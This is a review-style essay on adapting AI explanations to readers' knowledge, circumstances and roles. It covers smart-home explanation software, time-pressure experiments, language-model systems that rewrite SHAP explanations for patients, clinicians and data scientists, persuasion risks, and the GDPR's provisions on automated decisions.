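These systems give readers domain knowledge. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) looked at the knowledge readers already have by testing the same kinds of explanation on two tasks. One task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the other was to predict whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the subject of the first task.

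The reoffending experiment had 782 participants and the forest experiment had 561. Each participant judged 32 cases. For each case, they made a prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final prediction. A control group saw only the model's prediction, while the others also saw one of four types of explanation: how important each input was to the model overall, how much each input contributed to this prediction, similar past cases, or counterfactuals. Wang and Yin tested whether an explanation improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and helped them trust it when it was right and not when it was wrong.

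On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. On the reoffending task, *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that explanations showing each input's contribution achieved more of the aims than the other types. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve people's trust in this sense, even though they resemble how people explain things to each other.

Domain knowledge might matter because it helps people judge an explanation. If one attributes a prediction of reoffending to five earlier arrests, most people have some idea whether that is a good reason. But someone who knows nothing about forests can only trust the model when an explanation attributes a prediction of spruce to an elevation of 2,900 metres.

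However, Wang and Yin compared two tasks instead of varying how much people knew about one. Forests and criminal records differ in other ways, including how easy the inputs are to picture. Laypeople's "knowledge" of reoffending may also be partly prejudice. If so, an explanation could seem convincing because it matched a stereotype.

Familiarity doesn't guarantee better decisions either. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) also tested explanations of reoffending predictions. No type of explanation made people working with the AI more or less accurate on those tasks, though people were more likely to find the AI's help useful when the explanations were interactive. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that seeing an AI's prediction tended to make people more accurate, but found no conclusive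 evidence that adding an explanation improved accuracy further.

An explanation can add nothing for people who already know a lot, as may have happened with the fraud analysts. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments to estimate how much explanations could improve on the decisions people made without them. The potential improvement was much larger for spotting deceptive text, where all three types of explanation reliably improved decisions, than for judging whether a text was positive or negative, which most readers can do unaided. Explanations may therefore help most when people know enough to assess a reason but not enough to have thought of it themselves, though no experiment here tested this directly.

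### Can added text replace missing knowledge?

A doctor who doesn't know what the guidelines recommend for an HbA1c above 10 can read the relevant sentence and act on it. But judging whether a passage applies to a particular patient, or is relevant to the model's prediction, takes the kind of knowledge the passage was meant to supply. Chari and colleagues expected their system to help less experienced primary-care doctors most, but those doctors are also the least likely to notice a bad passage.

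An experiment could measure both effects by showing specialists and less experienced doctors the same patients with the risk score alone, with the attributions added, and with both attributions and guideline passages. Some scores and some passages would be deliberately wrong, and the outcome would be the treatment each doctor chose. If text can substitute for domain knowledge, the passages should bring the less experienced doctors' choices closer to the specialists' when the system is right, without making them more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

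## Situation: explanations in a smart home and under time pressure

A doctor may read a page of guidelines at a desk but have time for only one line of it with a patient waiting, despite knowing just as much in both cases. SAGE covers such circumstances under "setting", which includes when and how often people need explanations. Smart homes are a natural place to try adapting explanations to the situation, because their sensors and logs already record a lot about it.

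### Why the television went silent

*SmartEx* (Sadeghi, Herbold and colleagues, 2024) describes software that explains what automated homes and offices do. Many of these run on rules that the occupants set themselves, in the form "if this happens, do that". SmartEx works alongside the program that runs the rules and can read its logs.

In their example, Bob has set a rule for the television in an office kitchen. If it is playing while there is a meeting in a nearby room, it goes mute. Alice, a colleague, is playing music over lunch when the sound cuts out. She turns it back on and it cuts out again. (They could just as well be housemates with a rule about video calls.)

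SmartEx does not detect that Alice is puzzled. She has to ask, by saying "What just happened?", scanning a tag or using a dashboard. SmartEx then takes three steps:

1. **It traces the cause.** It lists every rule that can mute the television and searches the log for the one whose conditions were met at that moment and whose other actions happened at the same time. If a rule also dims the lights, for example, and the lights stayed bright, that rule was not the cause.
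2. **It looks up the circumstances.** These are whether the person is on a break, working or in a meeting, how often SmartEx has explained this event to them in the past three months, how technical they are, and whether they are the rule's owner, a co-worker or a guest.
3. **It chooses one of four levels of detail.** From most to least detailed, these are a full explanation, the facts that triggered the rule, the rule alone, and a simplified statement that somebody's rule was triggered.

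Alice, who is on a break and asking for the first time, gets the full explanation: Bob set a rule that mutes the television during meetings, there is a meeting in room 1, and the television was playing. Bob wrote the rule, so he is told only about the meeting and that the television was playing. Dana, a visitor, is told only that Bob has set a rule and that it has just been triggered.

The explanation Bob gets may leave out what he most needs to know, because SmartEx assumes that people remember the rules they set. In the story, he watches Alice struggle without realising that his own rule is responsible. The explanation Dana gets includes Bob's name but not when the sound will come back.

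### One person at different moments

Alice, Bob and Dana differ only in their roles, so the example doesn't show how SmartEx responds to a change of circumstances. Its published selection rules do. SmartEx starts with all four levels and makes four checks in a fixed order: what the person is doing, how often they have had the explanation, how technical they are, and their role. Each check removes the unsuitable levels, but SmartEx ignores a check that would leave nothing. It then gives the most detailed level that remains. For Alice, the first two checks alone give these results:

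| | First time | Second time | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a break | Full explanation | Facts | Simplified |
| Working | Facts | Facts | Simplified |
| In a meeting | Rule | Rule | Simplified |

Giving a busy user a shorter explanation makes sense, but shortening it because the user has received it before is harder to defend. From the third time on, Alice learns only that Bob's rule was triggered. She may not need to read the rule again, but the meeting is different each time, and it determines how long the television will stay silent. She may also be asking again because the earlier explanations didn't help.

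The order of the checks also creates a privacy problem. Dana is on a break and asking for the first time, so the second check leaves only the full explanation and the facts. Guests are supposed to get the simplified explanation, but the second check has already ruled it out when SmartEx checks her role. Taken literally, the published rules would override the role check and give Dana the full explanation, including the meeting in room 1. Sadeghi and colleagues report that she got the simplified one, so the software presumably works differently from the description. A privacy restriction should come first, and no other check should be able to override it.

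### What people made of the explanations

The 2024 paper shows only that SmartEx runs. Sadeghi and colleagues tried it in their own laboratory, reported one scenario, and left user studies for future work.

They have since built a simulated home that runs in a web browser. In *V-SHiNE*, Sadeghi, Scholz and colleagues (2026) mention a study in which 159 people tried context-aware and fixed explanations. In an abstract that appears to describe the same study, Sadeghi and colleagues report that explanations improved people's understanding and task performance, but that explanations adapted to context were not always better than simpler fixed ones. They conclude that no single type of explanation suits every case. The result could also mean that the software's rules for adapting explanations sometimes lead to poor choices.

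*From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) added counterfactuals to SmartEx and showed 17 people six confusing scenes. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. In one scene, the lights were at 70%. The causal explanation was "because there is only a single person in the room", and the counterfactual was that the lights would have been at 100% if someone had connected a device to the projector. People tended to prefer the causal explanation under time pressure and the counterfactual when they wanted to change something. They generally ranked no explanation last.

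The participants were a small group of personal contacts stating their preferences. Causal explanations did best in the opening scenes, which were either urgent or simple, so time pressure may not be the only reason. Participants had also just seen something confusing and had nothing else to do, which makes any explanation more welcome than it would be while they were cooking dinner.

Choosing a counterfactual also takes some common sense. In another example, Alice walks into her living room hoping to find it dark, but the lamp is on. The software rules out changes she can't make, such as an earlier time of day, and gives the explanation "The lamp would have been off if the room had been empty." That is true, but she can't act on it while staying in the room.

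### What it costs to sense the situation

SmartEx collects a lot of data just to choose between four levels of detail. It keeps a profile of each person and a three-month history of the events it has explained to them. It continually fetches device states and logs, and relies on other services to find out whether someone is in a meeting. The design also allows for information from social networks.

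An explanation can reveal information about other people, as when Alice learns about Bob's rule and the meeting. Similarly, a household member who reads "The hall light came on at 2 a.m. because the front door opened" learns when another member came in. Each of them may have agreed to the sensor without agreeing to share this information.

The inference can also be wrong. If a calendar shows a meeting that was cancelled, SmartEx may treat Alice as busy and give her too little detail. The same error could trigger Bob's rule and mute the television for no reason. A detailed explanation would let Alice look into room 1, see that it is empty and work out what went wrong, while the simplified explanation would hide the mistake.

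Detecting confusion automatically would require still more sensing. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) reports an online study with 66 participants that identified six physical reactions and eight emotions related to needing an explanation. Software could use these to decide when to explain something, but it would have to watch or listen to people in their own homes, and it could mistake a frown at the television news for a need for an explanation.

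Asking people how much explanation they want is often easier than inferring it. A short explanation with a "more" button lets Alice choose how much to read based on how busy she is, so the software doesn't need her calendar or a profile. Where software does have to infer something, it can show the inference and let people correct it. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026) applies this approach to household reminders. A chatbot can explain how information from the home shaped a reminder, and users can confirm, change or reject what it inferred.

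### Advice under time pressure

Swaroop and colleagues used their alien-medicine puzzles to study how people make decisions under time pressure. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for a correct but inferior one and 0 for a wrong one. The AI alone averaged 0.7.

Participants worked under one of four conditions. Some had no AI. Some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, and others saw both only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. The rest got a random mix of these three conditions.

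In the first experiment, each of the 159 participants worked with and without timers in alternating five-minute shifts. People who had worked under time pressure kept up the pace when the timers disappeared, so the shifts didn't separate the two situations cleanly. In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked for a single 20-minute session, either with timers or without. One timer counted down the session, and the other was for a suggested limit of one minute per puzzle, which participants could exceed.

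| | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without timers** | | | |
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| Advice immediately | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Random mix | 73% | 76 | 50% |
| **With timers** | | | |
| No AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice immediately | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Random mix | 73% | 54 | 44% |

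Without timers, the timing of the advice made little difference. With timers, showing advice immediately rather than after a first answer saved 14 seconds per puzzle but increased overreliance by 15 percentage points. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. A rise in overreliance can have little effect on accuracy because overreliance is measured only on the roughly 40% of puzzles where the AI's recommendation was not the best one. A 15-point increase therefore affects only about 6% of all puzzles, and some of those answers still earned half a point.

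The better version depends on the job. At these average speeds, someone with immediate advice would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and score about 22 points, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points for someone who had to answer first. Immediate advice is clearly better for getting through a queue. But when people are choosing between two medicines for one patient, the number of puzzles per hour is irrelevant, and the extra 14 seconds may be worthwhile.

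People who relied less on the AI scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while those who relied on it more did not reliably beat both. This comparison is partly circular, since anyone who copies wrong answers will score lower. But Swaroop and colleagues found much the same when they sorted people by their reliance in the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second half.

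### Adapting the advice during the session

As the section on personality described, people who over-relied on the AI seemed to do better on hard puzzles under time pressure when they had to answer before seeing its recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested a program that adapted to each person. On two easy puzzles, it waited for a first answer and then showed a deliberately wrong recommendation to see whether the person would switch. In a first experiment with 147 people, these two puzzles were enough to put 92% of them in the right group. In a second experiment with 526 people, it took about six minutes to reach the two test puzzles. After them, the program moved some people to the version designed for their group and some to the version designed for the other group.

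The version for over-reliers showed advice immediately when the AI was certain and showed none when it was uncertain. The version for everyone else showed the uncertain advice too, and asked for a first answer only on easy puzzles where the AI was certain. The table gives people's accuracy compared with the AI's, in percentage points, and their average time per puzzle:

| | Uncertain advice hidden | Uncertain advice shown |
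|---|---|---|
| Over-reliers | +3 (33 seconds) | −3 (38 seconds) |
| Others | +8 (40 seconds) | +5 (51 seconds) |

Over-reliers were significantly more accurate with the version meant for them. But the others did at least as well with the over-reliers' version, and with it they were significantly faster and found the AI more helpful. This is a proper test of matching, and the same version was best for both groups. If the groups were equal in size, tailoring would give an average of +4, and hiding uncertain advice from everyone would give +5.5. Swaroop and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from tailoring across all participants.

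Even the benefit for over-reliers depends on a condition that no real system can meet. The researchers knew the correct answers and counted the AI as "uncertain" exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so this version hid every wrong recommendation. A real AI is sometimes confident when it is wrong, and over-reliers would still see those recommendations.

### When to explain, how much, and when to stay quiet

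People expect most of what a smart home does, so the system only needs to explain those actions when someone asks. Unprompted explanations make more sense when the system blocks what someone is trying to do or needs something from them. Peña-Cáceres, Mestre and colleagues, in *Automatic generation of explanations in autonomous systems*, distinguish explanations of what a system has done from those that ask the user to act, and the system has to give the second kind without being asked. Explanations on request also have to be easy to find, as the tutoring program with the overlooked button showed.

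Someone in a hurry needs the cause they can check or change. In one V-SHiNE scenario, a heater can't be switched off, and the first explanation is that the room is below 15°C. The answer to a follow-up question adds that a window is open and it is cold outside. A one-sentence explanation should mention the window, because the person can close it, and leave the rest for a follow-up question.

Sometimes it is better to give no explanation. Two of the three kinds of explanation tested on fraud analysts slowed them down without detectably improving their decisions. In a smart home, receiving an explanation can also make people feel less in control of the lights. *The Effect of Explanation Design on User Perception* reports this finding from an online experiment on smart lighting. The 452 participants liked the idea of explanations nonetheless.

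The case for holding back advice is strongest when the AI is likely to be wrong and the person is likely to follow it. The adaptive program by Buçinca and Gajos did better than always giving people the answer. According to Harvard SEAS, it could show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer, depending partly on how confident the AI was.

Swaroop and colleagues always showed or hid the recommendation and its explanation together, so none of this is evidence for showing a recommendation alone. Their explanation was a single symptom, which was easy to check against the alien's chart. Removing it to save a few seconds would leave a hurried person with no quick way to tell whether the recommendation was wrong.

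## Language models that rewrite one explanation for several audiences

TAILOR, the 1980s program that described telephones, could adapt its descriptions only because researchers had entered every part and cause by hand. A designer can now get a language model to reword a feature attribution for a doctor, a patient or an engineer in seconds by changing a few words of the prompt.

Marusich and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, in which general users found stories based on SHAP values more convincing than the values alone in 93% of cases. The stories also greatly improved people's actual understanding of the model's reasoning, but people did not agree with the AI more often.

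But a sentence explaining a number can easily add claims that the number doesn't support. Suppose SHAP shows that someone's body mass index added 5 percentage points to their predicted probability of diabetes. "Your weight has raised your risk of diabetes" presents an effect on the model's output as a cause of disease. "Your lack of exercise counted against you" adds information that wasn't in the model's input.

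*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework with three levels. The first is meant to keep the explanation faithful to the model, and the last uses a language model to make it understandable to non-experts. An explanation that is accurate at the first level can still become false when the language model rewrites it, so checking the attribution beforehand does not prevent such errors.

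### XstrAI: a fixed card and three agents

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, which tries to control the wording. XstrAI starts from an "explanation card", a machine-readable record of one prediction that contains the person's data, the model's output, the SHAP values, the meaning of each input, and rules about what the text may not claim. The evidence on the card is the same for every reader, much as Zhong recommends, so the texts differ only in how they present it.

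Three agents, each a language model with its own instructions, then produce a version for each audience. The Framer plans the text, including the order of the inputs, the tone and any cautions. The Narrator writes it from the card and the plan. The Reviewer checks the draft for invented facts, effects given the wrong direction or size, claims about causes or diagnosis, advice on treatment or lifestyle, and a style that doesn't suit the reader. It scores the draft from 1 to 5 and either accepts it or asks for a revision. Depending on the problem, a rejected draft goes back to the Framer, the Narrator or both.

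In one stroke case, a draft for a patient listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had lowered the output. The Reviewer gave the draft a score of 2, and its feedback to the Narrator was to separate the inputs that raised the output from those that lowered it.

The software allows at most two revisions, which limits the cost, but the Reviewer may still reject the third draft. A hospital would then have to decide whether to show the patient the rejected draft or nothing.

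### One diabetes prediction in three versions

Musicco and colleagues tested XstrAI on models that predict diabetes and stroke. Here is an invented diabetes case that follows their rules. The model's average output is 50%, and its output for this patient is 70%. The card divides the difference as follows:

| Input | Value | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 148 mg/dl | +14 |
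| Age | 52 | +6 |
| Body mass index | 34 | +5 |
| Blood pressure | 70 mmHg | −3 |
| The other four inputs together | | −2 |

The three texts might begin like this:

| Reader | Text |
|---|---|
| Clinician | The model classified this patient as positive for diabetes (probability 0.70). Plasma glucose of 148 mg/dl contributed most, followed by age and a body mass index of 34. Blood pressure pushed the output down slightly. These are influences on the model and do not establish a diagnosis. |
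| Data scientist | The output is 0.70 against a base value of 0.50. The largest SHAP values are glucose (+0.14), age (+0.06), body mass index (+0.05) and blood pressure (−0.03). The remaining four features sum to −0.02. |
| Patient | The computer model put you in the group more likely to have diabetes. Your blood sugar mattered most. Your weight for your height and your age also pointed towards this result, while your blood pressure pointed away from it. This is not a diagnosis, so please discuss it with your doctor. |

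The patient's version has no numbers, and it mentions weight before age although age contributed more. XstrAI is designed to do this. In its patient texts, inputs that people may be able to change moved up by 0.62 places on average and the others moved down by 0.31. The order hardly changed for the other two audiences.

Mentioning weight first is reasonable, since nobody can change their age, but "Your weight mattered most after your blood sugar" would be false. Even the correct sentence may suggest that losing weight would lower the model's output, which SHAP values do not show. The Reviewer would reject explicit lifestyle advice, but the order of the sentences can imply the same advice.

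A fixed card also preserves any mistakes it contains. About 35% of people in the original diabetes data had diabetes, and about 5% of people in the original stroke data had had a stroke. Musicco and colleagues randomly removed people without the condition until each dataset was half positive, and they don't describe correcting for this afterwards. If a model's probabilities were accurate for the balanced data, an output of 70% would correspond to a risk of about 56% in the original diabetes data and 11% in the original stroke data. All three readers could then get consistent, well-written explanations that badly exaggerate the risk.

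### XstrAI against eleven simpler systems

Musicco and colleagues compared XstrAI's texts with texts from eleven other configurations. Ten were their own simpler versions of XstrAI. Some used a single prompt to write one general text, some named the intended reader in the prompt, and some added a reviewer but no particular reader. The eleventh was their reconstruction of Explingo, an earlier system that writes and grades one short text for everybody. The comparison therefore shows more about which parts of XstrAI matter than about how well it performs against rival systems.

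The main results for XstrAI's three versions were:

| | Clinician | Patient | Data scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 151 | 162 | 232 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 17.1 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| Direction of effects preserved | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Rank among 14 sets of texts | 1st | 1st | 3rd |
| "I understood the factors" (1 to 5) | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
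| Increased trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The 70% is the most worrying figure. Musicco and colleagues used a language model to extract from each text whether each input had raised or lowered the output, then compared the results with the card. Single prompts that only asked for a text for a patient preserved the direction 99% of the time. Some of XstrAI's losses may reflect vagueness rather than error. Its patient texts scored zero for preserving the inputs' values because they left the values out, so a text that left out a direction would probably lose marks too. Either way, the least reliable account of what the model had done went to patients, who are the readers least able to notice a mistake.

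Three other language models ranked all 14 sets of texts by how well they suited each audience. XstrAI ranked first for patients and clinicians, but two single prompts ranked above it for data scientists. The three models' rankings agreed well for patients and data scientists but poorly for clinicians. Musicco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the variety of acceptable clinical styles, but the disagreement also makes XstrAI's first place for clinicians less certain.

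The judges rated texts written for one audience as if they were meant for another, which a matching test requires. The patient version ranked first for patients but well below average for data scientists. This is good evidence that the versions differ in ways that seem to suit their readers. It does not show that anyone understood more, because nobody from any audience read a version written for another.

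Only 15 people judged XstrAI's texts, five for each target audience. The clinicians were medical specialists, and the data scientists had at least three years' experience. Laypeople stood in for patients, so they were not reading about their own health. Each person rated six texts written for their own audience and none from the simpler systems, so the ratings can't show whether the three agents wrote better texts than one prompt would have.

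The clinicians' trust calls for particular caution, because it is not clear that doctors benefit from texts that make them trust these models more. The diabetes model was right 68% of the time and the stroke model 77%, on data where guessing would give 50%.

*ProfileXAI* (2025) adapts the wording for machine-learning experts, domain experts and non-technical users, and also selects the explanation method, so the evidence can differ too. This could help when readers have different questions, but two readers may get different accounts because the software used different methods. A fixed card makes such differences easier to trace.

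### Explaining a robot's plan to three kinds of reader

*Mind the Prompt* describes COMPASS, a system that explains plans instead of predictions. In its main example, three robots and a worker must prepare foundations, install wiring and plumbing, and finish rooms on a building site. Planning software produces several plans for who should do what, which trade off cost against the chance of success. COMPASS then uses a language model to explain these plans to an AI expert, a finance or administration specialist, or a non-expert.

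COMPASS uses a prompt with blanks for the reader's profile, the level of detail, the tone and the format. It fills in the last three based on which settings similar readers have accepted and on an estimate of the reader's current attention or understanding. Because these can't be observed directly, COMPASS works with probabilities. For each setting, it estimates the acceptance rate *r* and then a value:

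*r* = (acceptances + 1) ÷ (acceptances + rejections + 2)

value = 5 + 15 × *m* × *r*^0.88

The multiplier *m* is 1 if the setting suits the reader's mental state, 0.75 if it partly suits it, and 0.5 if it doesn't. COMPASS averages over the states the reader might be in and chooses the combination with the highest expected value.

In the researchers' worked scenario, AI experts have accepted explanations in paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times. This makes *r* 30 ÷ 39 = 0.77, and the value of a well-suited paragraph is 16.9. After more feedback, the totals are 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, so *r* falls to 0.38 and the value to 11.3, and COMPASS switches to a step-by-step list. When the same expert returns at the end of a long day, COMPASS chooses a short explanation in bullet points because the expert's estimated attention is lower.

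The scenario shows that the mechanism responds to new information, but the scenario was scripted. COMPASS also assumes that other software, which the researchers did not build, can estimate attention.

Thirty-two people rated two explanations of each plan. The first used settings that COMPASS had chosen for the reader's profile, and the second used the detail, tone and format the reader had asked for. For the building site, 40 of the 96 ratings of these features went up, 30 went down and 26 stayed the same, which is a small gain given that readers got what they requested. Most participants said the second explanation helped them understand the plan better, but they had also already read about the plan once.

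### What it means to recognise the intended reader

The survey mentioned in the first section had only five participants, all academics with computer science backgrounds. They recognised the intended reader in about half of their answers for the building site and 62% for a farming example. Random guessing among the three profiles would have given 33%. Explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise, at 37% for the building site and 23% for the farm.

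The researchers suggest that technical terms such as "Pareto optimality" made the explanations for non-experts seem meant for experts. The model was instructed to explain that concept to every reader. The survey included every combination of profile, detail, tone and format, so half of the explanations for non-experts came from prompts that requested a technical, formal tone. The low recognition rate therefore partly reflects combinations that COMPASS might never choose for a non-expert.

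A version of an explanation can help readers even if they can't tell which audience it was written for. Munduku and Negre improved people's memory of a recommendation by changing only the order of six sentences, and an outsider would struggle to say which order was meant for whom. Still, if nobody can tell two versions apart, a designer should check whether the prompt changed anything that matters.

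Three language models judged XstrAI's texts and matched them to their intended audience in all 208 cases. The task was easy, because some texts were full of SHAP values and others had no numbers. A correct match mostly shows that a text fits a common idea of what patients or experts read. The text can still be inaccurate, and the patient texts often failed to preserve the direction of an effect.

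### Text beside a chart

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested text written by a language model on a larger group of 128 people, recruited online. Participants saw seven visualisations of AI systems, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. They saw all seven with an added text and all seven without, in either order. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

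| | Chart alone | Chart with text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 |

(The difference in trust is 0.26 before rounding.) Both differences were statistically significant, at 0.47 and 0.39 standard deviations of the individual changes. The people who had used XAI tools least gained the most. An earlier test with 63 people and texts from an older language model found similar gains of 0.43 and 0.30 points.

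Truss and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the extra trust was linked to greater perceived understanding. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points, and each extra point of perceived understanding was associated with 0.682 points more trust. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.239 points (95% confidence interval 0.115 to 0.380). The total rise in trust in this analysis was 0.255 points, so all but 0.016 points of it was linked to perceived understanding.

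This does not prove that feeling better informed caused the extra trust. Each person gave both ratings at the same time, and a clear, confident text could raise both directly. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have produced only an illusion of understanding.

The study can't rule that out because participants didn't have to predict an output, find an error or answer a question about a model. Perceived understanding can't replace such tests, since it was unrelated to actual understanding in Nimmo and colleagues' experiment. Truss and colleagues also didn't measure appropriate reliance, which would have required both correct and incorrect predictions and a record of which ones people accepted. An accurate account of a weak model should sometimes reduce trust, but average trust rose in all seven cases.

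Some of the texts also contained more than an explanation. The prompt had asked for any relevant accuracy improvements, and the circuit board text ends by reporting that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This is useful evidence that the system works, but it does not help anyone read the heatmap. People who saw only the heatmap did not get this information, so it may explain some of the extra trust. The circuit board also had the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points.

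The texts were not tailored either, since the prompt addressed non-technical users, engineers and decision-makers together and every participant saw the same text for a given chart. People with little XAI experience gained more, which might justify offering them the text first but doesn't show that different people need different texts.

### From tailoring to persuasion

Adjustments that make an explanation clearer can also make readers less likely to question or reject it. A designer might find that anxious patients ask fewer questions when the text starts with reassurance, or that busy managers approve more recommendations when it leaves out the doubts. Every sentence in these versions could still match the evidence. COMPASS is vulnerable to this problem because it learns from acceptances. If readers accept a wording because it sounds authoritative, COMPASS will learn to use it more often,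 whether or not they understood the plan.

Language models are good at persuasion. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 was more persuasive in conversation than a person was. In another, by Danry and colleagues (2025), deliberately misleading explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones. Personalising a message often makes it more persuasive, though a 2024 experiment with single messages found that personalised messages were no more persuasive than generic ones.

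In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, a language model's explanations increased reliance on the AI without detectably improving accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive versions may also have made people slower and worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. This effect appeared even though participants learned the right answer after every decision, and people in real jobs rarely get feedback that quickly.

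People are also poor at spotting an unfaithful explanation when they have no faithful one to compare it with. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which users who saw only one kind of explanation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with faithful ones. It also cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which users relied less on wrong answers when they were shown sources or inconsistencies in the explanation. Rewriting an explanation to read more smoothly may therefore hide inconsistencies that would have warned users.

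Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, looked for similar effects using language models in place of non-expert readers. They had language models write explanations from the SHAP values of a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. Language models given other prompts then acted as the readers and made 2,730 judgements in five experiments.

In the first experiment, the readers estimated how large the forecast's error was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had the text, a difference that could be due to chance. The text did not improve accuracy in any of the five experiments. When the inputs were unlike anything in the forecasting model's training data, the text made the readers worse at recognising that the forecast was unreliable. A comparison with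 uninformative text suggested that any text raised confidence, regardless of content.

These results are a warning about what well-written text can do, but they are not evidence about people, because the readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same two models that wrote the texts.

### Checking the text

A fixed card lets software check every claim against a record. Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in PONTE, which writes personalised explanations through repeated validation and adaptation, with a person involved.

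The checks are least reliable for texts that leave out the numbers, such as a patient's version, and these texts need checking most. Musicco and colleagues tested whether a text preserved the direction of each effect in two ways, by searching for fixed words and numbers and by using a language model. For Explingo's short texts, the fixed search found the right direction 7.5% of the time and the language model 99.9%. The texts were presumably correct, but simple rules could not detect the direction. When a text has no numbers, the designer therefore has to rely on one language model to check another.

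Even a perfect check of the text would not show what the reader concludes from it. If a patient reads "your weight also pointed towards this result" and decides that losing weight will prevent diabetes, the explanation has misled them even though the text passed the check.

### Testing whether readers can predict the model

A more direct test is to ask readers to predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tried this with GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related follow-up question, and had to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, even if they expected that answer to be wrong. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

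With the explanation, the average confidence of the 28 participants rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Measuring only confidence would have overstated how much the explanations helped.

The participants' notes show how explanations helped or misled them. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, which helped a participant predict GPT-4's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. The comparison was plausible, but it did not determine GPT-4's answer.

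Hong and Roth also used language models as judges to make the predictions, and the explanations helped these judges far more than they helped people. Averaged over the three models whose answers were being predicted, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people also answered, the language-model judge made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time. These differences are a good reason not to treat the rankings of XstrAI's texts, or the electricity experiments, as substitutes for tests with people.

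The test would suit XstrAI. Patients, clinicians and data scientists could each read all three versions, then predict the diabetes model's output for a new case. They could also say which inputs raised the first output and whether the text showed that losing weight would lower it. If the patient version is well tailored, patients should do better with it than with the other two versions or a text from a single prompt.

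But a reader who can predict all of a model's outputs may still trust it too much. XstrAI's diabetes model was wrong in about a third of cases, and such a reader could still accept every mistake. The test therefore also needs cases where the model is wrong, with enough information for a careful reader to notice the error.

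## The law: what a person refused by an algorithm must be told

When a company in the European Union lets software make an important decision about someone, that person often has a legal right to an explanation. The company therefore has less choice than the designers in earlier sections about who gets an explanation and what it includes.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, called CK in the court papers, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it owed CK no information beyond what she had received, which was a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her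 had "equal weighting".

In 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet told CK nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied. CK challenged that decision, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert said this included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had scored on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

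The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 22** gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but people can then generally ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision.
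- **Article 15(1)(h)** lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision.
- **Article 12(1)** requires that information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in a recital, which is part of the law's preamble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the dispute this caused among scholars. Some objected that recitals aren't legally binding, and Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that the articles together required an explanation in practice.

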